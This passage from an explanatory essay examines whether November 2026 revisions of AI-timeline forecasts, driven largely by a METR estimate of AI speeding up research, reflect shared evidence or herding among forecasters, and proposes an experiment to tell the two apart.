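These revisions could reflect shared evidence, herding or both. The AI Futures Project had a good reason to make a large change whatever anyone else thought, because the new evidence was so surprising. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%.

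They also published calculations that others can check. A straight-line projection of recent progress put the new kind of AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether it allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. A projection of how much AI speeds up employees' work put it in mid-2028. Among the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. Someone merely copying other forecasters would not need these calculations, although forecasters can also choose methods that support a date they already find convincing.

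Forecasts based on the same evidence aren't independent. Suppose METR's report rightly raises a reader's probability of fast progress from 50% to 75%. If three forecasters then announce 75% because they read the same report, the reader should stay at 75%. Counting their forecasts as three separate pieces of evidence would wrongly raise the probability from the original 50% to 96%.

The METR report was the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project's new forecasts, so an error in it would affect several forecasters at once. If the overall speed-up were 1.3 times, the lower end of METR's range, AI's own effect would be only about 1.2 times instead of 1.7. Another of the project's projections used Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI had automated, so it relied on evidence from the same company.

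The forecasters were also in direct contact. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project for help with much of the research and writing. Larsen may have passed on good arguments, so this help doesn't prove herding, but it means that Patel's revision adds less independent support. Patel (2026) recalls in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* having argued in public for a year and a half that current models lacked important learning abilities. Reversing a public position can be embarrassing, which suggests that the arguments were persuasive, but a dramatic change of mind also attracts attention.

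Not everyone who saw the evidence reached the same conclusion. In late November, Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists many sceptics as well as people who had moved their dates. This continued disagreement is some evidence against widespread herding. But agreement would not have proved herding, because honest forecasters with the same evidence should often give similar answers.

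If METR's report persuaded forecasters, those who read it before seeing the new forecasts should have moved about as far as those who read it afterwards. If they were herding, those who saw the forecasts first should have moved further and ended closer to the published dates. Researchers could test this by giving forecasters the report, recording their private answers, and then showing a random half the AI Futures Project's predictions.

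*Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that individual economic forecasters tend to revise their forecasts too much, while the average forecast changes too little. If AI forecasters do the same, some of the largest revisions of November 2026 will partly reverse, and the average forecasts of large panels will keep moving to earlier dates.

Kokotajlo has revised his dates in both directions. The AI Futures Project records that his median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 in August and about 2030 in November. These later dates are hard to reconcile with the idea that he always gives his audience an earlier one. In August 2025 he mentioned that he had had a good conversation with the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt and broadly shared his view, so other people may have influenced his later dates as well as his earlier ones.
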